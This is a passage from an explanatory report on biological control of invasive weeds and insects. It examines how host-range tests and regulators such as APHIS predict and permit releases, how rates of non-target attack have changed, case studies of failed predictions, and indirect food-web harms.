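The threshold is useful but rests on little evidence. Even if all 38 combinations had scored below 0.33 and escaped attack, the true attack rate could still be 7 per cent, which would produce that result about one time in 16. Fewer than 38 scored below the threshold, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers also chose the threshold to fit these cases, and most of the attacked plants were introduced relatives of the weeds, not native species. Landcare Research's *A prototype tool for calculating relative performance risk scores* presents the method as one of several tools and mentions a larger international dataset in preparation.

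A later North American study supported the approach, according to Landcare Research's *New Insights into Predicting Non-Target Impacts*. It also found that the usual tests could not eliminate the risk without rejecting some agents that would attack only their targets in the field.

New Zealand's regulators have already relied on the threshold. They approved a leaf beetle to control tutsan, a weedy St John's wort, even though the beetle could develop on tutsan's native relatives, because the combined scores for those plants were well below 0.33. Researchers could not run an open-field trial because they had been unable to grow the New Zealand plants in Georgia, where the beetle comes from. They plan to monitor the native plants closely, which will test the method on a case that was not used to set the threshold.

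### Petition, review and permit

In the United States, researchers submit their results to APHIS in a petition that describes the weed, the agent, its host range and any harm it might do. According to *Successes We May Not Have Had* (Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, 2014), a panel called the Technical Advisory Group then reviews the petition and recommends for or against release. Its members represent 17 agencies, countries and organisations, including Canada and Mexico. APHIS does not have to follow the recommendation.

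If the panel is in favour, APHIS consults tribal nations and the Fish and Wildlife Service, which can oppose a release that may harm threatened or endangered species. A petition that lacks support at this stage usually goes no further. If it has support, APHIS prepares an environmental assessment and, if it finds no significant impact, issues a permit covering the 48 contiguous states. Some states also require their own approval.

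The law obliges APHIS to refuse a permit if it has reason to believe that an agent threatens American agriculture or a listed species, so a permit can depend on how the agency interprets laboratory results. The starthistle weevil could develop on safflower in no-choice tests but left it alone in five open-field experiments, three of which were in the petition. The panel recommended release. APHIS refused because the weevil might harm safflower, and the weevil still had no permit in 2014. Under the panel's manual, reviewers should consider which plants an agent uses in the field. *Successes We May Not Have Had* argues that APHIS was in effect applying a zero-tolerance standard to no-choice results.

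### Testing parasitoids and predators

Agents released against insects have had less testing, partly because fewer laws required it. *Assessing Host Ranges for Parasitoids and Predators Used for Classical Biological Control* (Van Driesche and Reardon, 2004) reports that only a few countries, including New Zealand and Australia, then required a prediction of host range for these agents. The United States had no legal authority to require one.

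The tests are also harder to design. A pest's family may include thousands of native insects in the receiving country, many of them known only from museum specimens. Researchers may be unable to find a species they want to test, or to keep it alive once they find it. Keeping insects for testing requires a breeding colony, whereas plants can be stored as seeds.

Relatedness is a less reliable guide for parasitoids because they find and use their hosts in different ways. Some grow inside a living host and have to overcome its immune system. They may find it easier to follow relatives of their usual host onto a new plant than to cope with the immune system of an unrelated insect. Others feed from outside the host, often after paralysing it, and do not face this obstacle. They may attack unrelated insects that live in the same habitat, on the same plant or in the same kind of shelter, such as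 a gall or a tunnel inside a leaf.

Sands (1997) was more optimistic, judging Wapshere's method equally valid for agents released against insects. That is plausible for wasps that develop inside a living host. For other agents, a test list limited to the target's relatives could miss the insects most at risk, so it should also include unrelated insects that share the target's habitat, food plant or shelter.

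Researchers also collect the pest and other insects in the agent's native range and rear them to see which parasitoids emerge. This evidence is valuable because agents can be unselective in laboratory tests. In *Controlling Lygus plant bugs*, Haye, Kuhlmann and colleagues found that a European wasp proposed for use in Canada attacked every non-target species they offered it, whether or not it had a choice of hosts. Results can also depend on the size of the cage and on whether the wasp is hungry, has mated or has met the pest before. Van Driesche and Reardon wrote that researchers were only beginning to combine their knowledge of these factors into a standard approach.

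Field trials with parasitoids are rare because the insects move around, but eggs stay where researchers put them. To test a wasp that attacks the eggs of the brown marmorated stink bug, researchers fixed egg masses of that pest and four other stink bugs to leaves in mulberry and peach orchards. The wasp frequently attacked the other species' eggs too, as it had in the laboratory.

Barratt, Todd and Malone (2016), in *Selecting non-target species for arthropod biological control agent host range testing*, evaluated PRONTI, a tool that ranks insects by how important they are to test. They applied it to *Microctonus aethiopoides*, which has the wider host range of the two weevil parasitoids surveyed in New Zealand. PRONTI ranked several of the insects this wasp actually attacks highly, so it might have led to better predictions if it had existed before the release. The evaluation covered only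 one wasp, and biologists already knew which insects it attacked. Barratt and colleagues also caution that PRONTI takes considerable time to use.

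## Did testing lower the rate, and what did it cost?

Weed agents first released after 1990 have attacked other plants about half as often as those first released before 1960, and far fewer of them have come to live on those plants permanently. Better testing probably explains much of the improvement, although nobody can separate its effect cleanly from that of stricter permits. The number of new agents has fallen by more than half since the 1990s, and some biologists argue that regulators now refuse agents that would do much more good than harm.

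### Why the tests changed

After about 1960, researchers in the field themselves began testing agents on the weed's relatives instead of on crops. Müller-Schärer and Schaffner (2020), in *Biological control of plant invaders*, date the guidelines for weed agents to the late 1960s. The entomologists who wrote them drew on research into how butterflies and their food plants had evolved together, which suggested that related plants would share enemies. Guidelines for agents released against insects came much later.

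Critics concerned about native species pushed for the regular testing of native plants that began around 1990. Francis Howarth, an entomologist in Hawaii, asked in 1983 whether biological control was a panacea or a Pandora's box, and in 1991 he published an influential review of its environmental harm. Until then, most researchers had studied how to make agents more effective. In 1996 the ecologists Daniel Simberloff and Peter Stiling argued for treating foreign agents as "guilty until proven innocent". This would have reversed the burden of proof, since early importers had generally gone ahead unless somebody could show a danger to crops.

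Australia passed a Biological Control Act in 1984, which set out how to decide cases where people's interests conflict, and South Africa passed an Environment Conservation Act in 1989. New Zealand followed in 1996 with a law on hazardous substances and new organisms. The United States has relied on more general laws, including the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 and the Endangered Species Act. According to Hinz and colleagues, agencies put the policies under the 1970 act into practice only in the 1990s, so the date of a law is a poor guide to when testing changed.

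### The record by period

Hinz and colleagues divided the weed agents into three groups by year of first release. Of those first released up to 1960, 18.2 per cent have attacked native or useful plants, compared with 9.9 per cent of those from 1991 to 2008. The rate for the years between works out at about 14 per cent from their totals. The share of releases that led to an attack fell further, from 14.8 to 5.3 per cent.

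The decline per agent could be due to chance. If the rate had never changed, differences this large would turn up about 6 per cent of the time (P = 0.061), just above the usual threshold of 5 per cent. The paper reports a chi-square of 3.51 with two degrees of freedom, but that gives a P of about 0.17, and 0.061 is correct only for one degree of freedom. The decline per release looks much more secure (P < 0.001), but that test seems to treat every release as independent evidence, and releases of the same agent in five countries are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

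The clearest change is in sustained attack, which fell from 12 per cent of agents before 1960 to 1 per cent in 1991–2008 (P = 0.021). Only two agents from the later period have caused it, the gorse pod moth in New Zealand and the bug *Aconophora compressa* in Australia, and both were released by 1995. By subtraction, agents that caused only milder or unclassified attacks made up about 6 per cent of the early agents and about 9 per cent of the later ones, so the whole decline in the rate per agent comes from sustained attack.

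Testing is best suited to preventing this kind of attack. An agent can live permanently on a plant only if its young can grow up there, and starvation tests measure whether they can. Collateral damage has been about equally common in all three periods.

Undark reports that a 2020 update by Hinz and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of the agents released between 2009 and 2016 had attacked the wrong species, again counting any attack at all. This apparent further halving, from 9.9 per cent, rests on very few agents. Schwarzländer and colleagues counted 42 new agents worldwide from 2010 to 2017, so 5 per cent would be about two agents. If the true rate were still 9.9 per cent, there would be about a one in five chance that two or fewer of 42 agents attacked the wrong species.

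### Did the tests cause the decline?

The agents in the 2020 update had also been in the field for 11 years at most, and some for only three or four. That may not be long enough to reveal every attack on a non-target species. New Zealand released the broom seed beetle in 1987, and nobody found it on tree lucerne, a fodder shrub, until 1999. The 5 per cent figure will probably rise as more attacks are found.

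Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the agents released from 1991 to 2008, which had been in the field for about 10 to 28 years when Hinz and colleagues published their review. If it were the main cause, milder attacks should have become rarer too, and they did not. Sustained attack may take longer to recognise, though, because the agent has to reach isolated stands of the other plant. On the other hand, many attacks by early generalists probably went unrecorded, so the true decline could be larger than the recorded one.

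Reuse of proven agents could explain part of the decline per release, but not the decline per agent, because each agent is counted only once, in the period of its first release. But the rate per agent is biased toward showing a decline, because people have had longer to take older agents to new countries, where the agents may encounter new plants. Both rates fell, and their biases have different causes, so the decline was probably real.

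Introducing fewer agents would reduce the number of attacks, but not the share of agents responsible for them. In any case, introductions were still rising into the 1990s. Stricter permits would lower the rate only if the refused agents were more dangerous than the approved ones, and regulators learn which agents are dangerous largely from researchers' tests. Hinz and colleagues say that better tests, stricter rules or both could have lowered the rate. Their effects are hard to separate even in principle, because a test can lower the rate only if someone acts on the result.

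Some of the improvement needed no experiments. Hinz and colleagues write in *Successes We May Not Have Had* that nobody would now choose the thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* as a candidate, because collectors had found it on four genera of thistle in Europe. Those field records were enough to rule it out before testing began.

A change in targets is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. If recent programmes chose weeds with fewer native relatives, the rate would have fallen even with the old tests. The global review does not report how many native relatives the target weeds had in each period.

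The best evidence that testing lowered the rate is that later attacks were less often on untested plants and more often predictable. Among the attacks that followed releases in 1961–1990, 54 per cent were on plants that nobody had tested, compared with 16 per cent for releases in 1991–2008. Between the same periods, the share of attacks that researchers predicted, or could have predicted from what they knew, rose from 33 to 70 per cent. None of the other explanations for a lower rate would obviously produce this pattern.

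It also means that most recent attacks were not failures of testing. In some cases researchers knew that an agent could use a native plant but released it anyway, because they expected the attack to be brief or thought controlling the weed was worth the risk. The 9.9 per cent partly measures how much risk people were willing to accept.

### Narrower parasitoids

No comparable series of attack rates exists for parasitoids, but their importers have become more selective. Van Driesche and Hoddle classified 158 parasitoid species introduced between 1985 and 2015 by the breadth of their known host range. The share specific to a single host species or genus rose from 22 per cent in the first decade to 38 per cent in the second and 68 per cent in the third. The share that used hosts across a whole family or more fell from 50 to 40 to 12 per cent.

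Nearly all of the recent gain is at the level of the genus. Only 8 per cent of the parasitoids in the last decade were specific to one host species, a slightly smaller share than in the decade before. Part of the trend may also be an illusion, because biologists keep finding new hosts for an agent after its release and have had longer to do so for older agents. But the fall from 50 to 12 per cent is probably too large to be explained by this alone.

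These figures describe the agents people chose, and a narrower host range does not guarantee less harm. Taylor and Snyder point out that if testers overlook one or two extra hosts of a relatively specialised agent, it may have few non-target effects but unusually strong ones.

### Fewer new agents

People released 133 new species of weed agent in the 1990s and 61 in the 2000s. They released 42 from 2010 to 2017, a pace that would give about 50 for the full decade. Releases against insects have also declined.

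Caution is only one reason introductions have declined. Schwarzländer and colleagues attribute the decline in the United States to caution, after the thistle weevils and the cactus moth damaged the field's reputation and approval became much harder. They attribute Australia's decline mostly to funding cuts, which also reduced help for programmes in Asia, Africa and the Pacific. Rates of introduction have stayed fairly steady in New Zealand and South Africa, even though both countries regulate releases.

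The 2000s had 72 fewer new agents than the 1990s, and by a rough calculation this may have meant losing about 13 highly effective ones. The calculation assumes the same success rate as for the 468 weed agents released up to 2012, of which 84 (18 per cent) have heavily damaged their target in at least one place. At the rates for 1991–2008, about seven of the missing 72 would have attacked some other plant, and perhaps one would have caused sustained attack. At the rate from before 1960, about nine would have caused sustained attack.

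The answer depends on what the missing agents were like. If regulators and researchers mainly screened out the dangerous ones, the 1991–2008 rates understate the harm they avoided. If funding cuts removed agents roughly at random, those rates are about right and the loss was considerable. Some of the 13 would have been second or third agents against weeds that other agents were already controlling.

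Müller-Schärer and Schaffner cite a review of the few available studies, mainly from Australia and South Africa, which found that successful programmes returned between 8 and more than 3,000 times the money invested. Those figures leave out unsuccessful programmes, so they overstate what a government can expect from a new one.

### Five successes that might be refused today

In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz and colleagues describe five programmes that worked in the United States and argue that APHIS would refuse the agents if researchers applied to release them today.

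| Agent and target | Result | Probable obstacle today |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf beetle *Chrysolina quadrigemina*, against St John's wort | Reduced more than 800,000 hectares of the weed in California to under 1 per cent of that area | Can develop on a commercial ornamental and on native relatives |
| Gall mite *Aceria malherbae*, against field bindweed | Reduced the weed's biomass by over 95 per cent in many parts of Texas | Can breed on native relatives, two of them federally protected |
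| Two *Galerucella* leaf beetles, against purple loosestrife | Reduced the weed's cover by up to 95 per cent in Michigan | Eat crepe myrtle, a popular ornamental |
| Stem weevil *Mecinus janthiniformis*, against Dalmatian toadflax | Controls the weed in the north-western United States and British Columbia | Can develop on native relatives, one of them listed as endangered in Ohio |
| Leaf beetle *Gratiana boliviana*, against tropical soda apple | Reduced the weed's cover from 80–90 per cent to 5–10 per cent in two years | A few larvae matured on aubergine |

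The soda apple beetle is the most persuasive case. In cages where it could choose between plants, it laid an average of 68 eggs on the weed and 0.2 on aubergine. Researchers then searched 30 unsprayed aubergine fields in South America and found no beetles, and an open-field trial in Argentina gave the same result. Florida has thousands of acres of aubergine, and no damage had been reported when the paper came out in 2014. Yet the advisory panel later declined to recommend a related beetle, *Gratiana graminea*, that laid even fewer eggs on aubergine and whose larvae could not develop on it.

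The other two cases are less clear because calling those agents safe was partly a prediction. The bindweed mite had no recorded effects on its most vulnerable native hosts, but nearly all of these grow only in California, which had refused to allow the mite in. The toadflax weevil had barely reached the places where the plants at risk grow.

Of the 118 weed agents that the United States had released, Hinz and colleagues also picked five that fitted their argument. These cases show that strict rules can block good programmes, but not how often this happens.

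Their prediction that APHIS would refuse these agents relied heavily on its refusal of one other agent, the starthistle weevil *Ceratapion basicorne*, because it damaged safflower in the laboratory. APHIS has since reversed that decision. APHIS (2019) found that releasing the weevil would have no significant environmental impact, and according to UC Weed Science, a University of California blog, the permit followed that October after nearly two decades of research. APHIS had published its first environmental assessment in March 2009, so the refusal now appears to have delayed approval by about ten years rather than prevented it. Starthistle kept crowding out other grassland plants in the meantime.

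### Weighing benefits against risks

The laws that APHIS applies do not require it to weigh an agent's possible benefits against its possible harms. Hinz and colleagues propose instead comparing risks and benefits for a whole habitat, and giving more weight to what an agent attacks in the field than to what it can eat in a cage.

Undark reports that in 2024 George Heimpel, a biological control researcher at the University of Minnesota, and several colleagues also argued that conservationists may be missing chances to control invasive species, which themselves seriously threaten native ones. Heimpel thinks regulators should accept more risk when a pest is devastating and an agent is likely to work, and little or none when the pest is minor. He thinks they should also compare the release with the alternatives, including pesticides and doing nothing.

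Hawaii's wiliwili tree shows the risk of not releasing an agent. A foreign gall wasp reached the islands in 2005 and began killing the trees, and botanists started banking seeds in case the species died out. In 2008 Hawaii released an African wasp whose young eat the gall wasp's larvae. The release worked, and the entomologist Mark Wright thinks the tree might otherwise be extinct by now.

An agent can help a plant it attacks. The flea beetle *Aphthona nigriscutis*, released in North America to control leafy spurge, also feeds on a native spurge. At a site where the two plants grew together, 87 per cent of the native plants had feeding damage in 1999. By 2002 the beetle had reduced leafy spurge's cover from more than 50 per cent to less than 6 per cent. The native population had grown from 31 plants to 542, and fewer than 3 per cent of them had any damage. A regulator who considered only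 the risk of attack would have counted the native spurge as a reason to refuse the beetle.

Harms and benefits are harder to compare when they fall on different people. If an agent would save farmers money but might harm a native butterfly, somebody has to decide how much the butterfly is worth. Programmes that protect native species avoid part of this problem, because both the harms and the benefits are to native species.

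New Zealand has weighed benefits against risks since 1998, and by 2013 it had approved agents against 11 weeds and four insects without any sign of serious harm. But this approach can still reject good agents. Reviewers there concluded that New Zealand would not approve the St John's wort beetle today either, although it was one of the country's greatest successes and has done no known harm to populations of the weed's native relatives.

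### The case for precaution

Kayri Havens, chief scientist at the Chicago Botanic Garden, and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the use of biological control should be "less frequent, better regulated, and better monitored". They doubted that it works reliably and thought its dangers were well established. A reply, *Comment on Havens and Colleagues (2019)*, objects that all their examples of non-target attack came from first-generation programmes, which do not represent current practice.

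The reply is right about the examples, and the fall in sustained attack supports it, but it addresses only part of the case for precaution. The worst examples are bound to be old, because serious harm takes time to develop and document. Benefits are also uncertain when a regulator has to decide. About three in ten weed agents have never established anywhere, and many of the rest have done little damage to their targets. The people who estimate the benefits are often the ones who want to release the agent.

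The strongest argument for precaution is that regulators can reverse a refusal but not a release. APHIS could change its mind about the starthistle weevil after ten years, but nobody could have recalled the weevil if it had turned out to eat safflower. Hinz and colleagues accept that releases are irreversible, but reply that an invaded habitat does not recover by itself either. Both points are true, and which matters more depends on the pest. During the ten-year delay, starthistle damaged grazing land and wild plants, but the gall wasp could have wiped out Hawaii's wiliwili in the same time.

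## What has testing failed to predict?

Weed agents have rarely attacked plants that researchers had tested and judged safe. Most unpredicted attacks were on plants that nobody had tested. Host tests also can't predict the harm that passes through the food web when other species eat the agent, because they cover only what the agent itself eats.

### Predicted and unpredicted attacks

For each of their 132 cases of non-target attack, Hinz and colleagues judged whether the evidence available before release gave reason to expect it.

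| Prediction | Cases |
|---|---|
| Attack predicted or predictable | 49 |
| Attack predicted or predictable, but its extent underestimated | 21 |
| Attack not predicted, plant never tested | 58 |
| Attack not predicted, plant tested and judged safe | 4 |

The 70 predicted or predictable cases make up 53 per cent of the total. Warnings were less frequent than that, because "predictable" includes attacks that people could have foreseen but didn't.

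Nineteen of the 21 underestimated attacks involved three weevils released against thistles in North America: *Rhinocyllus conicus*, *Larinus planus* and *Trichosirocalus horridus*. European field records already showed all three living on several genera of thistle. Canadian researchers tested *Larinus* on five native thistles before releasing it in 1990. The results suggested that it was unlikely to attack native species, but it later attacked several. This is close to a false negative, and because that category has only four cases, reclassifying even one would matter.

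The breakdown is similar for sustained attack. Of the 43 cases, 21 were predictable, 20 involved untested plants and two were false negatives.

Hinz and colleagues express the four false negatives as 0.3 per cent of all releases. This makes testing look better than it was, because many early releases had little or no testing and so had few or no test results that could be wrong. At most 74 of the 132 cases involved tested plants, so testing missed at least four attacks in 74, or about 5 per cent.

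A regulator looking at a clean test result needs a different figure, the share of plants judged safe that agents later attack. Hinz and colleagues do not give that share, but it must be much lower than 5 per cent, because researchers often test dozens of plants for a single agent and, as far as anyone has noticed, agents have attacked very few of the plants judged safe.

### Plants missing from the list

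Hinz and colleagues conclude that a better choice of test plants could have avoided more than 90 per cent of the unpredicted attacks. This seems too optimistic, because 19 of the 132 cases were collateral damage to plants unrelated to the target, and most of these were unpredicted. For example, no sensible method would have put roses on the test list for a beetle that eats purple loosestrife. If all 19 were among the 58 cases on untested plants, better lists could have caught only 39 of the 62 unpredicted attacks, or 63 per cent, and someone would still have had to act on the results to prevent them.

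Most of these omissions are old, since releases made before 1990 led to 51 of the 62 unpredicted attacks.

The bug *Aconophora compressa*, which Australia released against lantana in 1995, shows that omissions can happen even in fairly recent programmes. It also attacked fiddlewood, a popular ornamental tree that nobody had expected it to use. When researchers later surveyed the bug more thoroughly in Mexico, where it comes from, they found it living on fiddlewood at low density and on plants in several other families.

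Hinz and colleagues think that if the importers had known this, they would probably have tested fiddlewood and predicted the attack. That is plausible, but a survey can easily miss an insect that is scarce on a particular plant. The insect's low density in its native range was also a poor guide to the damage in Australia, where the outbreak on fiddlewood was bad enough to cause public concern.

### The gorse pod moth

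All four false negatives involve agents released between 1982 and 1992. None of the four is known to have seriously harmed the plants it unexpectedly attacked, but the errors are useful to study because their causes differ.

The caterpillars of the gorse pod moth, *Cydia succedana*, eat the seeds inside gorse pods. New Zealand released the moth in 1992, and it now also attacks Scotch broom, French broom, tree lupin and a species of *Lotus*, all introduced plants. In *Why did specificity testing fail to predict the field host-range …?*, Paynter, Gourlay and colleagues (2008) traced the failed prediction to two causes.

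One problem was that the tested moths came from southern England, but the released stock also included the offspring of moths from Portugal. When researchers repeated the tests, the English moths again seemed unlikely to use other plants, while the Portuguese moths did better on them. Genetic analysis gave no sign that the two populations were separate species, so checking the moths' species would not have revealed the problem.

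The other cause was timing. In southern England the moth has two generations a year, one when common gorse flowers in spring and one when a second gorse species flowers in summer. The second species is uncommon in New Zealand. Researchers hoped that the second generation would use the autumn flowers of common gorse instead, but the moths emerge too early, so they lay eggs on other plants in the pea family that are flowering then.

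An early field survey also missed the attacks. Department of Primary Industries Victoria's *Application to release the gorse pod moth, Cydia succedana* (2012) includes a 2001 report in which researchers dissected seed pods from three release sites in New Zealand. They also checked Scotch broom and a species of *Lotus*, but found the moth only in gorse. However, they collected the pods in spring and autumn, and nearly all the attacks on other plants happen in summer. They also did not collect pods from French broom, which they had identified in laboratory tests as being at slight risk.

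Australia approved the moth in 2001, after tests on 79 species and cultivars, but postponed the release after learning of the attacks in New Zealand. The main concern in the 2012 application to go ahead with the release was lupin crops. In one no-choice test, 20 per cent of English larvae developed on white lupin, compared with 44 per cent on gorse. That gives a relative survival score of about 0.45, above the lowest score at which New Zealand's agents have attacked a plant. In a later test, no larvae survived on lupins.

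The Department of Primary Industries Victoria argued that the crops would escape attack because they form pods in spring, when gorse is available, and farmers harvest them before the second generation of moths needs another host. A trial in New Zealand supports this. Researchers put potted lupins in a stand of gorse full of the moths and found almost no attack in spring, but some attack on all four cultivars in late summer. The argument still depends on the moth and the plants developing at the expected times of year in a new country, and the New Zealand importers got that timing wrong.

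### The broom seed beetle

The broom seed beetle, *Bruchidius villosus*, attacks tree lucerne in New Zealand, although it laid no eggs on that plant in tests before release. Haines, Syrett and colleagues investigated why in *Ruling out a host-range expansion …* (2004).

British researchers had run no-choice tests on 13 other species, but not on tree lucerne. The beetle lays its eggs on pods, which tree lucerne does not form in Britain's climate. In New Zealand, researchers tested tree lucerne in quarantine, but only with broom in the same cage, and ran each comparison only once or twice. Australian researchers later made the same mistake of testing tree lucerne only alongside broom, and they too concluded that the beetle was specific to broom and its close relatives.

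In 2002 Haines and colleagues imported beetles from the original collection site in England and repeated the New Zealand test ten times. The beetles laid eggs on tree lucerne in four of the ten cages. If those results are typical, a test with one cage would miss the risk about 60 per cent of the time, and a test with two cages about a third of the time. The original result could easily have been bad luck. In 1985 researchers also kept the beetles with only broom pods for two weeks before testing, which may have contributed.

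Even a larger choice test might have been misread. In the repeat experiments, the beetles laid 18 to 26 times as many eggs on broom as on tree lucerne, which would suggest only minor damage in the field. Haines and colleagues report that the damage to tree lucerne seeds is substantial. Hinz and colleagues cite a New Zealand researcher's view that the beetle destroys a fairly low proportion of the seeds and is unlikely to reduce the plant's population. Both statements rest on unpublished information. They are compatible, because a plant can lose many seeds without becoming scarcer.

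### The acacia gall wasp and the parthenium beetle

South Africa released the gall wasp *Trichilogaster acaciaelongifoliae* in 1982 to control long-leaved wattle, an Australian tree. In choice tests, females tried to lay eggs in the buds of Australian blackwood, which foresters grow for timber, but no galls formed. After release, when the wasps became exceptionally numerous, they produced galls on blackwood, but the galls were underdeveloped and the attack soon stopped.

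Hinz and colleagues blame the lack of no-choice tests, but also say the cause is unclear. The wasp may attack blackwood only when overcrowding leaves too few buds on its usual host. A no-choice test would imitate part of that situation, but perhaps not the pressure of thousands of wasps on the same tree. The females' attempts to lay eggs were still a warning, but the absence of galls probably made it look unimportant.

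India imported the leaf beetle *Zygogramma bicolorata* from Mexico in the 1980s to control parthenium, an invasive weed in the daisy family. In tests before its release, the beetle did not eat any of the sunflower varieties that researchers offered it. It later ate young sunflower leaves in a few places in the state of Karnataka.

Jayanth, Mohandas and colleagues (1993), in *Parthenium pollen induced feeding by Zygogramma bicolorata*, found that pollen from the weed parthenium was landing on nearby sunflowers. The pollen contains parthenin, a chemical that stimulates the beetle *Z. bicolorata* to feed. In the laboratory, beetles began eating sunflower leaves treated with parthenin within six hours, and they also ate leaves dusted with the pollen. A test using clean sunflower leaves could not have revealed this, because the feeding depended partly on parthenin from the weed.

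But Jayanth and colleagues describe pollen as only one possible factor. The beetles also ate untreated leaves after four to seven days, and some populations ate sunflower more readily than others. The original tests may have been too short or used beetles unusually reluctant to eat sunflower.

The discovery caused alarm because sunflower is an important oil crop in India. Down To Earth's *Sunflower relish* (1993) reports that an agriculture ministry adviser told universities to stop breeding and distributing the beetle immediately. The article also says field surveys had proved that the beetle preferred sunflower to parthenium.

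But a field trial soon found little damage to sunflowers growing beside parthenium. Jayanth and Ganga Visalakshy (1994), in *Field Evaluation of Sunflower Varieties for Susceptibility to the Parthenium Beetle*, estimated that up to 4.81 million adult beetles were living in the two hectares of parthenium around their sunflower plot. They never found more than 316 beetles on the 651 sunflowers. Six plants had slight damage, and the beetles left after five days. Jayanth had a stake in the result, having worked on the original host tests, but the difference in numbers is too large to fit a preference for sunflower. The trial is weaker evidence about what hungry beetles do after they have stripped the weed. According to Hinz and colleagues, feeding on sunflower declined as parthenium became scarcer, and yields did not suffer.

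### Harm through the food web

An agent can pass every host test and still harm native species. The seed flies *Urophora affinis* and *Urophora quadrifasciata* are highly specific to knapweeds, a group of Eurasian plants that have invaded North American grassland. Their larvae spend the winter in galls inside the flower heads, where deer mice eat them. The flies became very numerous but for decades did little to reduce spotted knapweed, so the mice had a large extra supply of food. The mice also eat the seeds of native plants, and the ecologists Dean Pearson and Ragan Callaway found that this reduced the number of new native plants.

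In Australia, the seed fly *Mesoclanis polana* feeds on bitou bush, a South African shrub that has invaded the coast. Parasitoids that attack the fly also attack native seed-feeding insects, so more flies support more parasitoids, which then attack more of the native insects. Ecologists call this process, which also occurred in the wasp experiment on Åland, apparent competition, because the two prey species seem to be competing when they only share an enemy. The Australian evidence comes from comparing sites with different numbers of flies, so other differences between the sites could explain part of the decline in native insects.

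Of the ten agents that meet the strict standard for documented harm, only these three flies had indirect effects. All three are specialists, and none quickly brought its target under control.

A specialist that fails to suppress its target can do more indirect harm than one that succeeds, because it keeps its own food supply and so remains abundant as food for other animals. A hillside with 10,000 knapweed flower heads, each containing two fly larvae, would provide mice with 20,000 larvae every winter for as long as the knapweed remained. If the flies reduced the knapweed by 95 per cent and still left two larvae in each head, the mice would have only 1,000.

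Seed feeders are especially likely to be in this position. Many weeds produce far more seeds than have room to grow, so an insect can destroy most of the seeds without making the plants much scarcer. Spotted knapweed may have declined substantially about 30 years after the flies established, once the seed stored in the soil had run out. If so, the extra food for mice should have shrunk then too.

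A biological control agent can also cause indirect harm by succeeding. The tamarisk beetle threatened an endangered bird because it was good at stripping the shrubs where the bird nests. Choosing effective agents therefore reduces the risk of feeding native predators and parasitoids, but not the risk of removing something that native species have come to depend on.

Host tests cannot detect either problem. For the knapweed flies, the test results were reassuring and correct. To predict what happened next, researchers would have needed to know how much the flies would reduce knapweed, which animals would eat them, and what else those animals ate. Hinz and colleagues recommend testing whether an agent is likely to be effective before releasing it. They also mention a proposal to study the agent's food web in its native range, which could help predict the food web it will join.

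Researchers in New Zealand have made some progress with a simpler method, which is to check whether a related native insect already feeds on the target weed in a similar way. If one does, the agent is at greater risk because that insect's parasitoids may also attack it. For this reason, they gave low priority to a moth they were considering for use against Japanese honeysuckle. Parasitoids attack ten of the 28 insect and mite agents surveyed there. In this group, parasitoids attacked eight of the 15 agents that had failed to control their targets but only one of the nine that had succeeded. These small numbers suggest that agents attacked by native parasitoids often fail, probably because the parasitoids hold them back.

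Hinz and colleagues left indirect effects out of their review because researchers have documented so few. Their figure of 13.1 per cent therefore covers only species that agents attacked directly.

### Can an agent's host range evolve after release?

Researchers can test only the insects they have in the laboratory, and the descendants of those insects may evolve to be different. Biologists disagree about how much this matters. Kayri Havens, the botanic garden scientist who wants biological control used less often, told Undark in 2025 that many insects facing starvation will evolve a preference for "a slightly different plant". Quentin Paynter, who helped to develop New Zealand's scoring method, replied that a jump to a plant outside the fundamental host range is "vanishingly rare". Hariet Hinz, the lead author of the global review, said that such a jump would require a whole set of changes,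 not just a change in one gene. The entomologist Daniel Gruner said that nobody can ever rule evolution out.

Havens, Hinz and George Heimpel are partly talking about different things. Havens describes a shift to a similar plant. Hinz and Heimpel accept that a specialist may gradually come to prefer a very close relative of its usual host, but they consider a move to something entirely new very unlikely.

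Van Klinken and Edwards drew the same distinction in 2002, between an agent evolving to make better use of a plant it can already live on and an agent gaining a plant it could not use before. They found no recorded case of a plant-eating insect rapidly gaining a host it could not already use. An insect that cannot survive on a plant at all leaves no offspring there, so natural selection cannot improve its ability to use that plant.

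An agent could more plausibly become better adapted to a host it already uses, and some wild insects have changed quickly. In one American population of checkerspot butterflies, the share of females that preferred to lay eggs on an introduced European weed increased from under 10 per cent to more than 50 per cent over eight years. The butterfly was not a biological control agent, but the change shows that host preference can evolve this quickly.

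Van Klinken and Edwards estimated that more than 51 weed agents could probably use non-target plants in the field, but they found only one, the St John's wort beetle (*Chrysolina quadrigemina*), that might have become better at doing so, on an ornamental in California. The evidence for genetic change was a laboratory comparison using only 30 newly hatched larvae. One suspected case among more than 51 agents is encouraging, but few researchers have repeated the original tests after release, so other cases could have gone unnoticed.

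Some reports of evolution came from confusion over the term "host shift", which biologists often used when they meant only that somebody had seen an agent on another plant. One paper counted 20 such shifts, including the acacia gall wasp's, without claiming that any was genetic. Later papers cited them as possible examples of rapid evolution.

The broom seed beetle, which uses tree lucerne in New Zealand, provides a more direct test. Beetles from the original English site also accepted the plant. They should have refused it if the beetle had evolved to use it in New Zealand, so Haines and colleagues concluded that the beetle's host range had not expanded.

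There are good theoretical reasons to expect little change in most agents. Most of the population usually lives on the target weed and does well there, so there is little pressure to adapt to a poorer host. The released insects also often descend from a few founders, which limits their genetic variation. These reasons become weaker in the situation Havens has in mind, where the agent succeeds and the survivors have less of the weed to live on.

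Van Klinken and Edwards also argue that useful mutations are too rare to worry about, since the chance of any particular one is less than one in ten billion a year. But at the density of parthenium beetles in the Indian field trial, about 4,000 hectares of weed would hold ten billion beetles, enough to expect a particular mutation up to about once a year. The better argument is that an insect usually needs several changes at once to find a new plant, lay eggs on it and grow there. Van Klinken and Edwards accept that a single chemical could sometimes be the only barrier, in which case any of several mutations might remove it, but they knew of no example.

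Plants that an agent can already use, but badly, are the greater practical concern. When New Zealand approved the tutsan beetle, for example, it assumed that the beetle's low scores on native plants would stay low. The moth that became better at living on sumac in quarantine shows that performance can improve within a few generations, at least when an insect has nothing else to eat. To check whether this happens in the field, researchers could collect agents from a native plant some years after release, repeat the original test and compare the scores.

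## How far can the counts be trusted?

The recorded rates of attack are almost certainly too low, because few researchers check what an agent eats after its release. The undercount is probably large for mild attacks on plants and smaller for serious harm to them. For agents released against insects, hardly anyone has looked closely enough to estimate the undercount.

### How people find out about an attack

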